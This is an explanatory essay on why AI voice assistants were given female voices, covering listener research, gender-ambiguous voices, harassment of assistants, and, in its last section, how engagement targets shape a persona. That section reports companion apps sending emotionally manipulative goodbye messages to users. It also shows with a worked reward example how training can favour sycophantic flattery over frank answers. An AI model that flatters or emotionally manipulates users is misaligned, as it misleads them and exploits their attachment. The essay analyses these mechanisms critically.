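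Outsiders have offered other theories. Justine Cassell of Carnegie Mellon University suggested that the British voice evokes a valet. Engadget (2011) reported that the analyst Tim Bajarin thought technology companies avoided male voices because of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Others have speculated that users in countries with a male Siri want a more authoritative voice. The same default has been explained as a preference for a servant and as a preference for an authority, so it is poor evidence for either.

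Amazon's decision is better documented. Alex Spinelli, who ran the team that built Alexa's software, said the aim was to create the computer from *Star Trek*, and "the Star Trek computer was a woman", according to NHPR's *The Push For A Gender-Neutral Siri* (2018). Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, preferred the name Alexa. He also took part in a months-long review of voices and approved the final choice, according to the journalist Brad Stone's reporting in *Alexa's Original Human Voice Actor Uncovered in New Book* (2021). Stone traced the voice to Nina Rolle, a voiceover artist in Colorado, though neither she nor Amazon would confirm it.

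Amazon has publicly cited testing as its reason. Daniel Rausch, an Amazon vice president, said in 2018 that the company's research had found a woman's voice "more 'sympathetic' and better received". Amazon later told a reporter for DW's *Sexy Siri, you made a fool of everyone* (2019) that female voices came across as friendlier than male ones. It did not say how many men's voices it had tried or how close they came. Both reasons may be true, but if the team already had a female computer in mind, the tests may have mostly confirmed a choice it had already made.

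The Halo video games explain Microsoft's choice of a female voice for its 2014 assistant better than the research the company cited. Microsoft named the assistant after Cortana, a female artificial intelligence in the games, and had Jen Taylor, the actor who played her, voice the American version. A man's voice would have made little sense under that name. Microsoft also presented the choice as the result of research, which may have reassured the company. *Alexa, what's your gender?* (infonews.ca) quotes a spokeswoman who said Microsoft had thought "long and hard" and found a "certain warmth" in female voices that people associate with helpfulness. *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?* (Blakemore, 2024) cites a 2017 Microsoft statement that called a female voice "the stronger choice" for a helpful, supportive and trustworthy assistant.

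Google gave a technical reason, rather than users' preferences, for the female voice its Assistant launched with in 2016. Brant Ward, a product manager, told Business Insider that Google had wanted a male voice, but the guidance at the time was that text-to-speech systems, which read text aloud, worked better with female voices because their higher pitch was easier to understand.

This can't be a general rule about synthetic speech. Until the 1980s, most listeners took the voices of consumer systems for male, and the MIT researcher Dennis Klatt struggled to make them sound convincingly female, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Bitching Betty Speaks*. By Ward's own account, later systems became "more tuned to female voices", so female voices may have had the advantage because engineers had put more effort into them. The advantage evidently didn't hold in every language either, because until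 2019 the Assistant had only a male voice in Italian and Korean.

Google's writers had also given the Assistant a detailed backstory as a young woman. James Giangola, who designed the Assistant's personality, described her as the youngest daughter of a research librarian and a physics professor in Colorado. She had won $100,000 on a children's quiz show and enjoyed kayaking. The backstory makes it harder to believe that audio engineering alone determined the voice's gender, though the writers may have invented her after the engineers had settled on a voice.

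### Do users prefer female voices?

Amazon and Microsoft both cite users' preferences as a reason, and some independent evidence supports the existence of those preferences. In the best-known academic study, published in 2011, Karl MacDorman and colleagues at Indiana University compared what people said about synthetic voices with an implicit measure, which infers a preference from people's responses without asking them to state one. They did this to detect social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

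Both men and women said they preferred the female voices and described them as warmer. On the implicit measure, women still preferred female voices, but men showed no preference. The university's summary doesn't include the number of participants or the size of the preference, so it's unclear whether the preference was large enough to matter to a designer.

A commercial test gives a better idea of the size of the preference. For *U.S. Consumers Do Express a Preference for Female Gendered Voice Assistants* (2019), the trade publication Voicebot and two partners had 240 people rate four voices, one human and one synthetic of each gender, on a scale from 1 to 5.

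| | Female voice | Male voice |
|---|---|---|
| Human | about 3.8 | 3.90 |
| Synthetic | about 2.4 | 2.12 |

The female scores are calculated from the percentages Voicebot published. Listeners rated the synthetic woman 12.5 per cent higher than the synthetic man, a difference of only about a quarter of a point. The difference was 11.9 per cent among women and 14.3 per cent among men. With human voices, the man scored slightly higher, though within the margin of error. The gap between human and synthetic voices was more than five times as large as the gap between the synthetic woman and the synthetic man, so a company that wanted happier users had much more to gain from making its voice sound natural than from making it female.

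The test used only one voice in each category, so it can't distinguish a preference for female voices from a preference for that particular voice. The listeners were also Americans, who had spent years hearing assistants with female defaults, so some may have preferred what they were used to. Voicebot itself called the difference "by no means decisive".

Other studies disagree about which listeners have the preference, and about whether it lasts when the task changes:

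- In a 2018 study of 105 people, both men and women said they liked female voices better, and found the male voice more off-putting as the content became more opinionated, according to *Alexa or Alex?* (2018).
- In *Who Finds This Voice Attractive?* (2024), a large listening experiment, men found female voices more attractive than male ones, while women showed no significant difference. This is close to the reverse of MacDorman's implicit result, although attractiveness is not the same as suitability for an assistant.
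- Callers to an automated system that collected health information often found a male voice more usable, though not more trustworthy, as Live Science's *Gender, Tone of Automated Phone Voice Affects Caller Experience* reports.

The late Stanford researcher Clifford Nass liked to tell a story about German drivers who complained to BMW because they didn't want directions from a woman. If the story is true, the same sort of market research that led Amazon to give Alexa a female voice in America would have led BMW to give its navigation system a male voice in Germany, and both companies would have been following a stereotype.

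The evidence supports a modest preference for female synthetic voices among American listeners, but the preference is too small and varies too much to justify one default for everybody. It might justify launching with a woman's voice if a company could afford to build only one, which was a constraint when each new voice was slow and expensive to produce. But a company with two good voices can ask each user which they prefer, so the average preference is no longer a reason to choose for them.

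### The criticism, and what the companies replied

In May 2019 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published a report called *I'd Blush If I Could*. The title was Siri's reply to a user who called it a bitch. In the chapter *The Rise of Gendered AI and Its Troubling Repercussions*, UNESCO argued that female assistants teach people to expect women to be obliging. Assistants nearly always have a woman's voice, and they answer blunt commands at any hour, however rude the speaker.

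To support its argument, UNESCO cites Calvin Lai, a Harvard researcher on unconscious bias, who says that people's gender associations depend on how often they encounter them. If so, millions of daily commands to a female voice could strengthen the link between women and assistance, and people might then penalise real women who don't behave like assistants. This is plausible, but UNESCO offers little direct evidence that owning an assistant changes how anyone treats women. Some of its other points are more speculative, such as its worry that Siri's short answers could lead people to expect unsophisticated answers from women.

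UNESCO's account of the companies' reasoning was better supported. It pointed out that people tend to hear female voices as helpful and male ones as authoritative, so a test of which voice suits an assistant partly measures listeners' ideas about who ought to assist. It also linked the choice to the people making it, citing *Wired*'s finding that only 10 to 15 per cent of AI researchers at leading technology companies were women. But the report overstated how uniform the assistants were, listing Siri as having only a female voice at release although British users had a male one.

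UNESCO also noted that an assistant's gender comes partly from its script. Writers gave the male versions more exact quantities and the female versions more personal pronouns and vaguer words, such as "a few". When a male voice read the female script, focus groups found it unsettling and untrustworthy. Adding a male voice to a character written as a woman therefore doesn't make the persona neutral.

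The sociologists Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy took the argument further in *The Smart Wife* (2020). They argue that companies developed these devices to do "wifework", the domestic duties that have traditionally fallen to wives, as The Conversation's *Apple's Siri is no longer a woman by default* explains. On this view the voice is only part of the problem, because an assistant that keeps the shopping list and the family calendar would still be doing a wife's traditional job if it sounded like a man. This criticism is harder to answer with a new voice setting, but it is also less clear what a company should change, since many men and women want help with these tasks.

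The companies mostly answered UNESCO's narrower complaint about voices. After the report came out, Google gave its technical explanation and pointed to the male voices it had since added. Amazon had already defended Alexa's voice by citing its listener research. Heather Zorn, who directed Alexa's engagement team, said they were mindful of an "obligation and opportunity" to represent Alexa positively, especially for girls and women. Apple said nothing. Jodie Wallis of the consulting firm Accenture was franker than the companies. She conceded that female assistants reinforce stereotypes but argued that developers were following research on what people respond well to. She described the incentive accurately, but a company that profits from a stereotype still bears some responsibility for repeating it.

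### New voices and new defaults

UNESCO asked companies to stop making assistants female by default and to explore genderless voices, according to Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases*. Some companies had begun making changes before UNESCO's report. Apple gave Siri users a choice of male and female voices in 2013. Google added a male voice, named "Voice II", in October 2017, as Android Police (2017) reported. Microsoft announced a male Cortana voice in November 2019, and one of its vice presidents attributed the change to user demand. Amazon did not give Alexa a male option until 2021.

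Offering a second voice in the settings does little to reduce the effect of a default, because most people leave settings alone. Google got round this when it labelled the Assistant's voices by colour and began giving new users one of two basic voices, one male and one female, at random. Because the assignment is random, the share of people who switch away from each voice would be much better evidence of what users prefer than a panel of 240, but Google does not appear to have published it.

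On March 31, 2021, in a test version of its iPhone software, Apple added two English voices and removed the female default, so people setting up Siri in American English had to pick a voice. It also replaced the labels "male" and "female" with numbers. Apple presented this as part of its "long-standing commitment to diversity and inclusion". Gruber thought an explicit choice was the right answer, and Apple told him that everyone sees the voices in the same order, which mixes old and new. The change was narrower than many headlines implied, because the new setup applied to English, while in 2019 Siri had defaulted to a female voice in 17 of its 21 languages.

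### ChatGPT's voices and the dispute over Sky

OpenAI has described its casting in more detail than the makers of older assistants, but only after people began asking whether it had imitated a film star. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the company worked with independent casting directors and producers in early 2023 to write criteria for the voices. They wanted actors who came from diverse backgrounds or spoke several languages, and voices that felt timeless, inspired trust and were easy to listen to. One criterion asked for a "warm, engaging, confidence-inspiring, charismatic voice with rich tone", but none of the published criteria mentions gender.

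The call for actors went out on May 10, 2023, and drew more than 400 submissions in under a week. Actors recorded sample ChatGPT replies on subjects from mindfulness to travel plans. The casting team picked 14 of them, then narrowed the list further and presented its favourites to OpenAI, where an internal team chose five. Those five recorded in San Francisco in June and July. On September 25, OpenAI released the voices as Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky, names that don't clearly belong to a man or a woman.

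Joanne Jang, who led the Model Behavior group, told *The Washington Post* that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, made the final choice alone. Jang said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was travelling for much of the casting and was not closely involved.

Sky attracted relatively little attention until May 13, 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated its new GPT-4o model live. In the earlier voice mode, one model wrote a reply and another read it aloud. GPT-4o produced speech directly, so it could laugh, tease and change its tone in mid-sentence. When a researcher said he was showing the audience how useful and amazing ChatGPT was, it told him to stop because he was making it blush. Five years earlier, UNESCO had taken the title of its complaint from a Siri joke about blushing. Many viewers found the demonstration flirtatious. Altman posted a single word, "her", the title of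 a 2013 film in which a man falls in love with an AI assistant voiced by Scarlett Johansson.

OpenAI's account of the casting explains how Sky got its voice but not its flirtatious manner, which came from the model's training and instructions. OpenAI has not said whether anyone asked for that manner or whether staff simply liked what the model did and presented it on stage.

Fortune's *OpenAI says chatbot voice is not an imitation of Scarlett Johansson* (2024) reported that OpenAI said it was pausing Sky after users quickly compared the voice to Johansson's. Johansson then said in a statement that Altman had asked her the previous September to voice ChatGPT, telling her that her voice would be comforting to people, and that she had declined. She said he tried again through her agent days before the demonstration, but OpenAI went ahead before they could speak. She was shocked and angry at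 how similar the voice was, she said, and her lawyers had written to OpenAI to ask how the voice was made.

Altman replied that the voice was "never intended to resemble" Johansson's and belonged to another actor, whom OpenAI had cast before contacting Johansson. He apologised for not communicating better. OpenAI's dates support his claim about the casting, since the actors had finished recording by the end of July and Altman spoke to Johansson on September 11. The *Post* also reported, citing the actor's agent, that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to the actor. But OpenAI did not add Altman's first approach to Johansson to its public timeline until May 22, two days after she had disclosed it.

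Speech researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky for NPR with the voices of about 600 actresses. They found Johansson's voice more similar to Sky than 98 per cent of the others were, though Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's often came out closer. Overall, the evidence is against the accusation that OpenAI hired an imitator. But Altman clearly wanted people to think of the film, because he twice asked its star to take part and then posted its title. OpenAI did not bring Sky back, even when it expanded ChatGPT's selection to nine voices that September.

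### The current voices

The main AI assistants now differ a good deal in their names and in how a user ends up with a particular voice. Ramona Vijeyarasa, a legal scholar at the University of Technology Sydney, wrote in January 2026 that AI assistants "almost always default to female", which is too sweeping for these assistants.

- **Siri** keeps its woman's name, but Apple's American English setup asks users to choose among numbered voices. One of the options is a gender-neutral voice recorded by a member of the LGBTQ+ community, according to Blakemore.
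- **Alexa** fits Vijeyarasa's description best. It has a woman's name and the original female voice as its default, with a male voice available to those who look for it.
- **Google** split new Assistant users between a male and a female voice. Its newer assistant, Gemini, has a name with no obvious gender, and Google launched its live conversation mode in 2024 with ten voices named mostly after stars and constellations.
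- **Copilot** took over from Cortana, which Microsoft has discontinued. The 2024 voices had names from the landscape, such as Canyon and Meadow.
- **ChatGPT** offers feminine, masculine and more neutral voices under names such as Ember, Sol and Juniper, according to TechRadar's *Why are so many AI assistants female by default*.
- **Claude** has a name that is usually a man's. When Anthropic introduced spoken conversations in 2025, it named the five voices after textures and sounds, including Buttery and Mellow.
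- **Grok** has a name of no particular gender, but xAI gave its voices human names, among them Ara for a woman and Rex for a man.

Neutral labels make it harder for outsiders to count defaults, because they have to listen to a voice like Meadow to know whether it sounds male or female. Offering equal numbers of male and female voices also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (2026) examines platforms that sell synthetic voices in categories such as "flirty" and "submissive", with equal numbers of male and female voices in each. Listeners still described the female voices more often as submissive and sexualised, and the male voices more often as dominant.

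## What does a gendered persona change in how people treat an assistant?

Most research on this question goes back to an experiment by Nass, Moon and Green (1997), in which 40 people had a tutoring session with a computer that spoke in a male or a female voice. The topics included computers and technology, and love and relationships. Participants then took a test on the material and rated the computers on traits such as competence and friendliness. The computers had no name, face or backstory, so the voice was the only cue to gender.

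The researchers found all three stereotypes they were looking for: that praise from a man carries more weight, that women in a dominant role are less likeable, and that each sex knows more about its traditional subjects. For example, people thought the female-voiced computer knew more about relationships and the male-voiced one more about technology.

Nobody had misled the participants about what was speaking, so Nass and colleagues inferred that people apply gender stereotypes even to things they know are machines. They called this tendency "extremely powerful", which is a strong claim for a study of 40 people. A study that small can show that a voice alone can trigger a stereotype, but it gives only a rough idea of how large the effect is.

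Later experiments have given mixed results. Linguists repeated the tutoring session with 85 American undergraduates, this time as an app with Amazon's synthetic voices. Each student heard facts about relationships from one voice and facts about technology from another, one male and one female. The voice's gender made no significant difference to what students remembered, or to how competent, knowledgeable, likeable or helpful they found the tutor. The same ratings did show a bias against tutors with a Spanish accent, so the questionnaire could detect prejudice. But the students averaged about 20 years old and nearly three-quarters were women, so other groups might respond differently.

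In another experiment, people who worked through eight requests with a female-voiced assistant found it more likeable but less competent than did people who had a male-voiced one. A review of research on robots concluded that a robot's apparent gender has little effect on whether people like or accept it, but more effect on which stereotypes they apply to it.

### Trust, apologies and interruptions

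The effect may depend on what the assistant is doing. In *Female by Default?* (2021), Tolmeijer, Wahdatehagh and Bernstein played voices of different gender and pitch to 234 people online, in one task where the assistant helped the user and another where the user was supposed to comply with it. Listeners trusted female voices significantly more when they were assisting, according to *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022). UNESCO's argument would predict this result, which suggests that people are more comfortable with a woman's voice that helps than with one that gives orders.

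Tolmeijer and colleagues also tested a gender-ambiguous voice and found no significant difference in how much people trusted it and the gendered voices. They took this as a sign that companies could use gender-ambiguous voices commercially. The result is encouraging, but an exploratory experiment of this size could easily miss a small difference.

In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, Mahmood and Huang (2023) of Johns Hopkins University recorded both what people did and what they thought. The 40 participants, 21 women and 19 men, ordered shopping through a smart speaker that an experimenter operated from behind a partition. Each participant used six assistants, two with feminine voices, two with masculine voices and two with ambiguous voices. Every assistant made a planned mistake, such as hearing "flour" as "flower", and then either apologised or offered a $10 credit.

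Men talked over the assistant during the mistake in 19.8 per cent of trials and women in 9.6 per cent. The odds were about 2.3 times as high for men, although with so few participants the true figure could plausibly be between 1.1 and 4.9. The voice's gender had no significant effect on interruptions, and men talked over the masculine voice too, so the difference doesn't show that men were ruder to female assistants in particular.

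The voice did affect how much men reacted in other ways. On average, they smiled, laughed, nodded or otherwise reacted without words 1.08 times per session with a feminine voice and 0.53 times with a masculine one. The gap widened when the assistant apologised, to 1.47 against 0.61. Mahmood and Huang describe this as a preference for apologetic feminine assistants, but the count also included people shaking their heads or throwing up their hands in confusion, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean the men were pleased. One participant also laughed 13 times at the apologising assistants, which is a lot in such a small sample.

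The ratings only partly fit the usual stereotypes. Participants found the feminine voice warmer than the ambiguous one (4.03 to 3.79 on a five-point scale), but also more competent than the masculine one (4.00 to 3.83). With other factors set aside, the voice explained about 9 per cent of the variation in each rating, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect. But the feminine and masculine voices came from different free websites, and participants thought the feminine one sounded more human, so some of its advantage may have come from better speech synthesis. Synthesis quality also mattered far more than gender in Voicebot's listening test.

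### Does a neutral voice stay neutral?

Mahmood and Huang, at Johns Hopkins, made their gender-ambiguous voice by raising the pitch of a masculine voice by two semitones. On a scale from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine), it scored 3.25 in a pilot with 16 people but 3.93 in the main experiment. Most of their findings about the ambiguous voice are therefore about a voice that people heard as fairly masculine and rather robotic.

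The best-known attempt at a neutral voice is Q, a non-commercial project from 2019 that its makers presented as genderless. Two of its producers said that half of 4,500 listeners rated the voice as ambiguous, a quarter heard it as male and a quarter as female (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022, *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*). Q was therefore neutral on average, but half of the listeners still heard a man or a woman.

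Mooshammer and Etzrodt ran a more careful test with 343 German speakers. They adjusted the pitch and resonances of a Google voice to produce male, female and ambiguous versions of an assistant called Kim, a name Germans give to both sexes. Each participant heard one version talk about aeroplanes, love or penguins, which the researchers chose as masculine, feminine and neutral topics. Only 20 per cent of the people who heard the ambiguous version chose the midpoint of the scale. The midpoint was labelled "neither/I cannot judge", so some of them may have been unsure.

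| Voice | How its makers produced it | What listeners heard |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Designed to sound genderless | Half heard it as ambiguous, a quarter as male and a quarter as female |
| Mooshammer and Etzrodt's Kim | Google voice with altered pitch and resonances | 46% leaned male, 34% leaned female, 20% chose the midpoint |
| Tolmeijer and colleagues' voice | Google voice lowered by three semitones | 58% male, 42% female |
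| Mahmood and Huang's voice | Masculine voice raised by two semitones | Leaned masculine, at 3.93 out of 5 |

Most listeners who heard the ambiguous voice as male or female chose "rather male" or "rather female" instead of an end of the scale, whereas about 90 per cent of those who heard the clearly gendered versions chose an end. The ambiguous voice evidently made people less certain, which may be the most a designer can hope for. In *Breaking the Binary*, a review of 36 studies, De Cet, Obaid and Torre (2025) prefer "ambiguous" to "neutral" because they think designers can make gender less prominent but can't remove it.

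The topic Kim discussed had no significant effect by itself on whether listeners heard a man or a woman. But people who considered their topic feminine heard a voice about two points more female, on the five-point scale, than people who considered theirs masculine. Mooshammer and Etzrodt think listeners use the topic as a clue to the speaker's gender. The influence could also run the other way, because hearing a woman may make the subject seem more feminine. In *New study! How visuals shape the way we perceive voice assistant gender* (2025), listeners tended to hear Quinn, Apple's gender-neutral Siri voice, as more female, especially next to a woman's portrait.

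In the Kim experiment, listeners rated the female voice highest on emotional traits such as empathy (2.47 out of 5), the male voice lowest (2.05) and the ambiguous voice in between. This ordering matches the traditional stereotype, but the choice of voice explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in those ratings. Listeners also thought all three voices were better at getting things done than at emotional matters, perhaps because they thought of Kim as a device.

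A gender-ambiguous voice can have drawbacks too. *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (2024) tested 3,684 adults in five studies with methods registered in advance. People rated products less favourably when an ambiguous voice described them than when a clearly male or female one did. The paper's best explanation was that listeners had rarely heard such voices, so the dislike might fade as they became more common. That makes an ambiguous voice a difficult choice for a company, which would have to accept worse ratings at first in the hope that listeners got used to it.

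Gender-ambiguous voices don't necessarily please the people they are meant to include. In *Hearing Ambiguity*, De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues (2025) asked 222 people in Britain, with equal numbers of men, women and non-binary people, to rate six such voices. Non-binary listeners trusted the voices least and felt the most aversion to them. One of the six had been developed with non-binary and transgender people, and non-binary respondents to an earlier survey had rated it highly for trust and intelligence. Consulting the community evidently doesn't guarantee a good reception in every test.

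*Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender* (Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers handle the gender of robots, assistants and other agents, found that a third of studies varied gender without checking what participants perceived. Mahmood and Huang did check at Johns Hopkins, and their result for the ambiguous voice suggests that participants in some of those studies may have perceived a different gender from the one reported.

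### Harassment

Many people talk to assistants about sex or insult them, though estimates of how many vary widely. In *#MeToo* (2018), Cercas Curry and Rieser used keywords to estimate that about 4 per cent of 360,000 conversations between American customers and a chatbot in a university competition included sexually explicit remarks. Other researchers had put abuse at 11 or 30 per cent, and Vijeyarasa's article for UTS cites a 2025 study that put it at up to 50 per cent. These studies can't all have been counting the same thing, so it makes little sense to quote any one figure as the rate of abuse.

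Cercas Curry and Rieser condensed the real remarks into 35 prompts and sent them to Siri, Alexa, Google's assistant, Cortana and several other chatbots. The four commercial assistants mostly dodged by giving no answer, offering search results or saying they didn't understand, but Siri usually told off people who used sexual insults. Chatbots trained on recorded conversations more often gave replies that people could take as flirting. Even a model the researchers had trained on text with the profanity filtered out answered a question about its breasts with "How about you ask me?" That answer may not reflect a flirtatious character, since a vague reply to a sexual remark is easy to read as an invitation.

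The following year, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, collected 2,441 replies to abuse and recruited 472 people to judge them by workplace standards. On a scale from 0 to 1, polite refusals scored highest, at 0.48, while flirting and insulting the user back scored lowest, at 0.34. Men and women gave similar rankings, but people aged 45 and over rated jokes much lower than younger people did. The companies rarely used the highest-rated reply, with Alexa politely refusing only 2 per cent of the time and Cortana 17 per cent. However, the raters judged other people's exchanges, and the experiment didn't test whether a polite refusal makes anyone stop.

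Neither of these studies can show whether a feminine persona attracts more abuse, because they didn't compare otherwise similar male and female assistants. *Gender Affordances of Conversational Agents* (Brahnam and De Angeli, 2012) compared conversation logs from nine chatbots: three with male bodies on screen, three with female bodies, a male and a female one without bodies, and a robot. Users directed more sexual attention and swearing at the female chatbots and applied negative stereotypes to them more often.

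Vijeyarasa cites similar results from an experiment in which 18 per cent of interactions with a female figure focused on sex, against 10 per cent with a male figure and 2 per cent with a robot. The female figure's share was nearly twice the male figure's, but the male figure's was five times the robot's, so presenting an assistant as any kind of person may matter more than presenting it as a woman. She also cites a Brazilian bank's female chatbot that received 95,000 sexually harassing messages in a year, but there is no male chatbot to compare it with, and the bank's large number of customers could partly explain the total.

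The evidence that feminine assistants receive more sexual abuse is reasonably good, though much of it concerns older chatbots with pictures rather than present-day assistants with voices. The descriptions of female voices as submissive in *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* are consistent with this evidence but do not amount to harassment.

In 2019, UNESCO made the further claim that this changes how people treat women. Cercas Curry and Rieser also thought that habits might carry over, citing older research on computers and social behaviour, studies of violent video games, and reports of children picking up bad manners from voice assistants. This evidence gives decent reason to suspect an effect, but none of it measures the effect on how people treat women.

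A direct test would randomly give households a male or a female assistant and compare how their members treated women some months later. None of the harassment studies did anything like this. The experiments since 1997 mostly show that people apply their existing ideas about men and women to machines, whereas UNESCO claims that assistants change how people treat women. That may well be true, but the case for making assistants refuse sexual remarks doesn't depend on it, since users consider refusal the most appropriate reply.

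### Chatbots that only type

People give ChatGPT a gender even though it has no voice until a user turns one on and OpenAI's documents call it "it". In *ChatGPT is more likely to be perceived as male than female* (2023), Jared Wong and Jin Kim reported five preregistered studies with 1,552 participants. Participants tended to see ChatGPT as male whether or not they had watched a demonstration of its abilities, and whether they answered on a scale or gave it a name. The tendency could reverse when the researchers highlighted ChatGPT's ability to give emotional support.

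The situation also affects what people expect from a chatbot with no gender cues. In *How Can I Help You?*, Pinelli, Sarda and Bry asked people about chatbots on commercial websites. Participants expected a more masculine chatbot in stereotypically male situations and a more feminine one in stereotypically female situations. The study measured which gender people thought suitable, which may differ from the gender they would perceive after using the chatbot for a few minutes.

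Wording is another cue to gender, and it is stronger in some languages than in others. English speakers of any gender say "I", but Japanese has several words for "I", some of which suggest a male or a female speaker. In an experiment that De Cet and colleagues describe, researchers had ChatGPT's voices use different ones. Listeners generally imagined a character who matched the word, and were confused when the feminine Juniper voice used *boku*, which men typically use. A company could therefore change its assistant's apparent gender in Japanese by changing one word in a system prompt.

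Gendered cues don't lead everyone to see an assistant as male or female, though. In one study that Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite, 20 per cent of participants described Alexa as neutral or as something other than male or female, despite its woman's name and voice. Half the participants talked about it without using gendered language.

If emotional support makes ChatGPT seem more female, a company that trains its assistant to be warmer may also make it seem more feminine, even if nobody there has discussed gender or mentioned it in the company's behaviour documents. Wong and Kim explicitly drew attention to emotional support, so researchers would need to test whether small changes in warmth have the same effect. Their results are also from 2023, before ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions more users and OpenAI made voice a much bigger part of it.

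There is some evidence that a chatbot's gender affects what people do with its advice. Mahmood and Huang describe research in which people preferred a masculine chatbot's recommendations for practical products, such as headphones for work, while a feminine one did better with products bought for pleasure, such as drawing supplies. This would interest a company that wants its assistant to sell products, but it doesn't show that a chatbot's gender affects how long people talk to it.

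### Attachment and longer use

None of the experiments described so far measured attachment or followed people to see whether they came back to the assistant. The shopping study at Johns Hopkins took about 45 minutes and the Kim experiment about ten. Their closest measures were ratings of trust, warmth and likeability from people who had just met the assistant.

One could still argue from them that a feminine voice seems warmer, that warmth makes people attached, and that attached people use the product more. The first step has only modest support, because the differences in warmth are small and vary from study to study. The second step is about warmth, which a company can increase or reduce in a voice of any gender. Even if both steps hold, a small difference in warmth would probably make an even smaller difference in attachment.

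The nearest thing to direct evidence is a four-week trial of ChatGPT that researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2025. People who used a voice of a different gender from their own reported more loneliness and emotional dependence at the end of the trial. This was one comparison among many, so it needs repeating. If the result is replicated, it would count against the idea that female voices in particular make people attached, because the women in that group were listening to a male voice.

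The claim that companies choose feminine personas to keep people using their assistants is still an assumption. Harassment makes it harder to check, because an hour of sexual insults counts as an hour of use in engagement metrics. Google could test it by comparing how many people in its two randomly assigned voice groups were still using the Assistant a few months later.

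## How can an engagement target end up shaping a personality?

A company that can compare how long people stay with two voices can also compare how long they stay with two manners of speaking. It has more reason to act on the result if its revenue grows with every message than if its revenue hardly depends on how much people chat.

### What each kind of revenue rewards

A subscriber pays the same each month however many messages they send, and each message uses computing time that the company must pay for. A company that earns its money from subscriptions therefore has no direct reason to draw a conversation out. Its ideal customer gets a quick answer, decides it was worth the money and renews. But people also renew because they like the assistant, so the company has a reason to make it likeable as well as useful.

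When advertising funds an assistant, every extra message is another chance to show an ad, so longer sessions and more daily users directly increase revenue. A learner driver who asks about the rule on retests and then leaves earns the company less than one who stays to talk about nerves.

People who pay for a companion app are buying a character's manner, such as its affection or flirtation, and someone who would miss the character is unlikely to cancel. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, writes that consumer companion apps typically make money from engagement, which gives them an incentive to make users feel they would lose something by leaving. The paper cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotionally manipulative messages when users tried to say goodbye, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" These tactics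 significantly increased engagement in a general-population sample. They fit the incentive, but the audit doesn't establish how they got into the apps. A writer could have scripted them, or a model could have learned them.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists commercial incentives and engagement objectives among the possible causes of traits such as a companion's anxious need for reassurance. It gives the example of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement. The paper presents most of these links as hypotheses for others to test.

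The main companies mix these sources of revenue differently. OpenAI sells subscriptions and shows ads in ChatGPT's free version. Anthropic, which sells largely to businesses and developers, said in February 2026 that Claude would stay ad-free. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and in December 2025 it began using people's conversations with Meta AI to help choose the ads they see. Google also earns most of its money from advertising, but it sells subscriptions to fuller versions of Gemini. xAI launched its animated companions in July 2025 as a feature for paying subscribers.

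On this basis, the pressure to prolong conversations should be strongest at Meta and weakest at Anthropic. But incentives don't determine what a company does. An advertising business can choose to protect its users' time, and a subscription business that is losing money may still try to gain users because investors pay for growth.

### Engagement as a reward signal

A metric can shape the persona most directly through training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores a model's responses with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The signals chosen and the weight given to each determine how the trained model behaves. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

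An invented example shows why the weights matter so much. Suppose the learner driver writes, "The examiner failed me for nothing, didn't she?" and describes pulling out in front of a van. A frank answer says kindly that this would count as a serious fault. A flattering answer agrees that the examiner was unfair. The company gives each answer a score for quality and a score for approval, where approval stands for whatever users do that the company counts as a good sign, such as a thumbs-up, another message or a visit the next day. The reward is

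(1 − w) × quality + w × approval,

where w is the weight on approval. The frank answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for approval, and the flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. The frank answer's reward is then 0.9 − 0.3w, and the flattering answer's is 0.7 + 0.2w. They are equal when 0.2 = 0.5w, so training favours flattery once w exceeds 0.4.

| Weight on approval (w) | Reward for the frank answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
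|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Quality still counts for more than half of the reward at the point where training starts to favor flattery, so a manager could truthfully say that the company puts quality first even though its assistant flatters users.

The tipping point also varies between conversations. It equals the frank answer's lead in quality divided by the sum of that lead and the flattering answer's lead in approval, which here is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 0.4. On a vaguer question, such as whether a user's short story is good, graders may see a quality difference of only, say, 0.05. If the lead in approval stays the same, flattery wins once w exceeds about 0.14. With a single weight of 0.3, the model would therefore be frank about driving faults but flatter users about their short stories, and tests on factual questions would miss this.

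In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes a model's behaviour once the rewards are set. Companies usually train a model to earn more reward while limiting how far it drifts from its starting behaviour. In the idealised version of this training, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β measures how hard the company pushes for reward.

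Suppose the model initially flatters the learner driver 20 per cent of the time, and w is 0.6, so the flattering answer leads by 0.1. After training, the model flatters about 40 per cent of the time with β at 10, and about 83 per cent with β at 30. If w is only 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.1, and training with β at 30 cuts flattery to about 1 per cent. Training can therefore turn a small difference in reward into a large change in character, in either direction. It can't increase flattery much if the model almost never flatters to begin with, because there is little to amplify.

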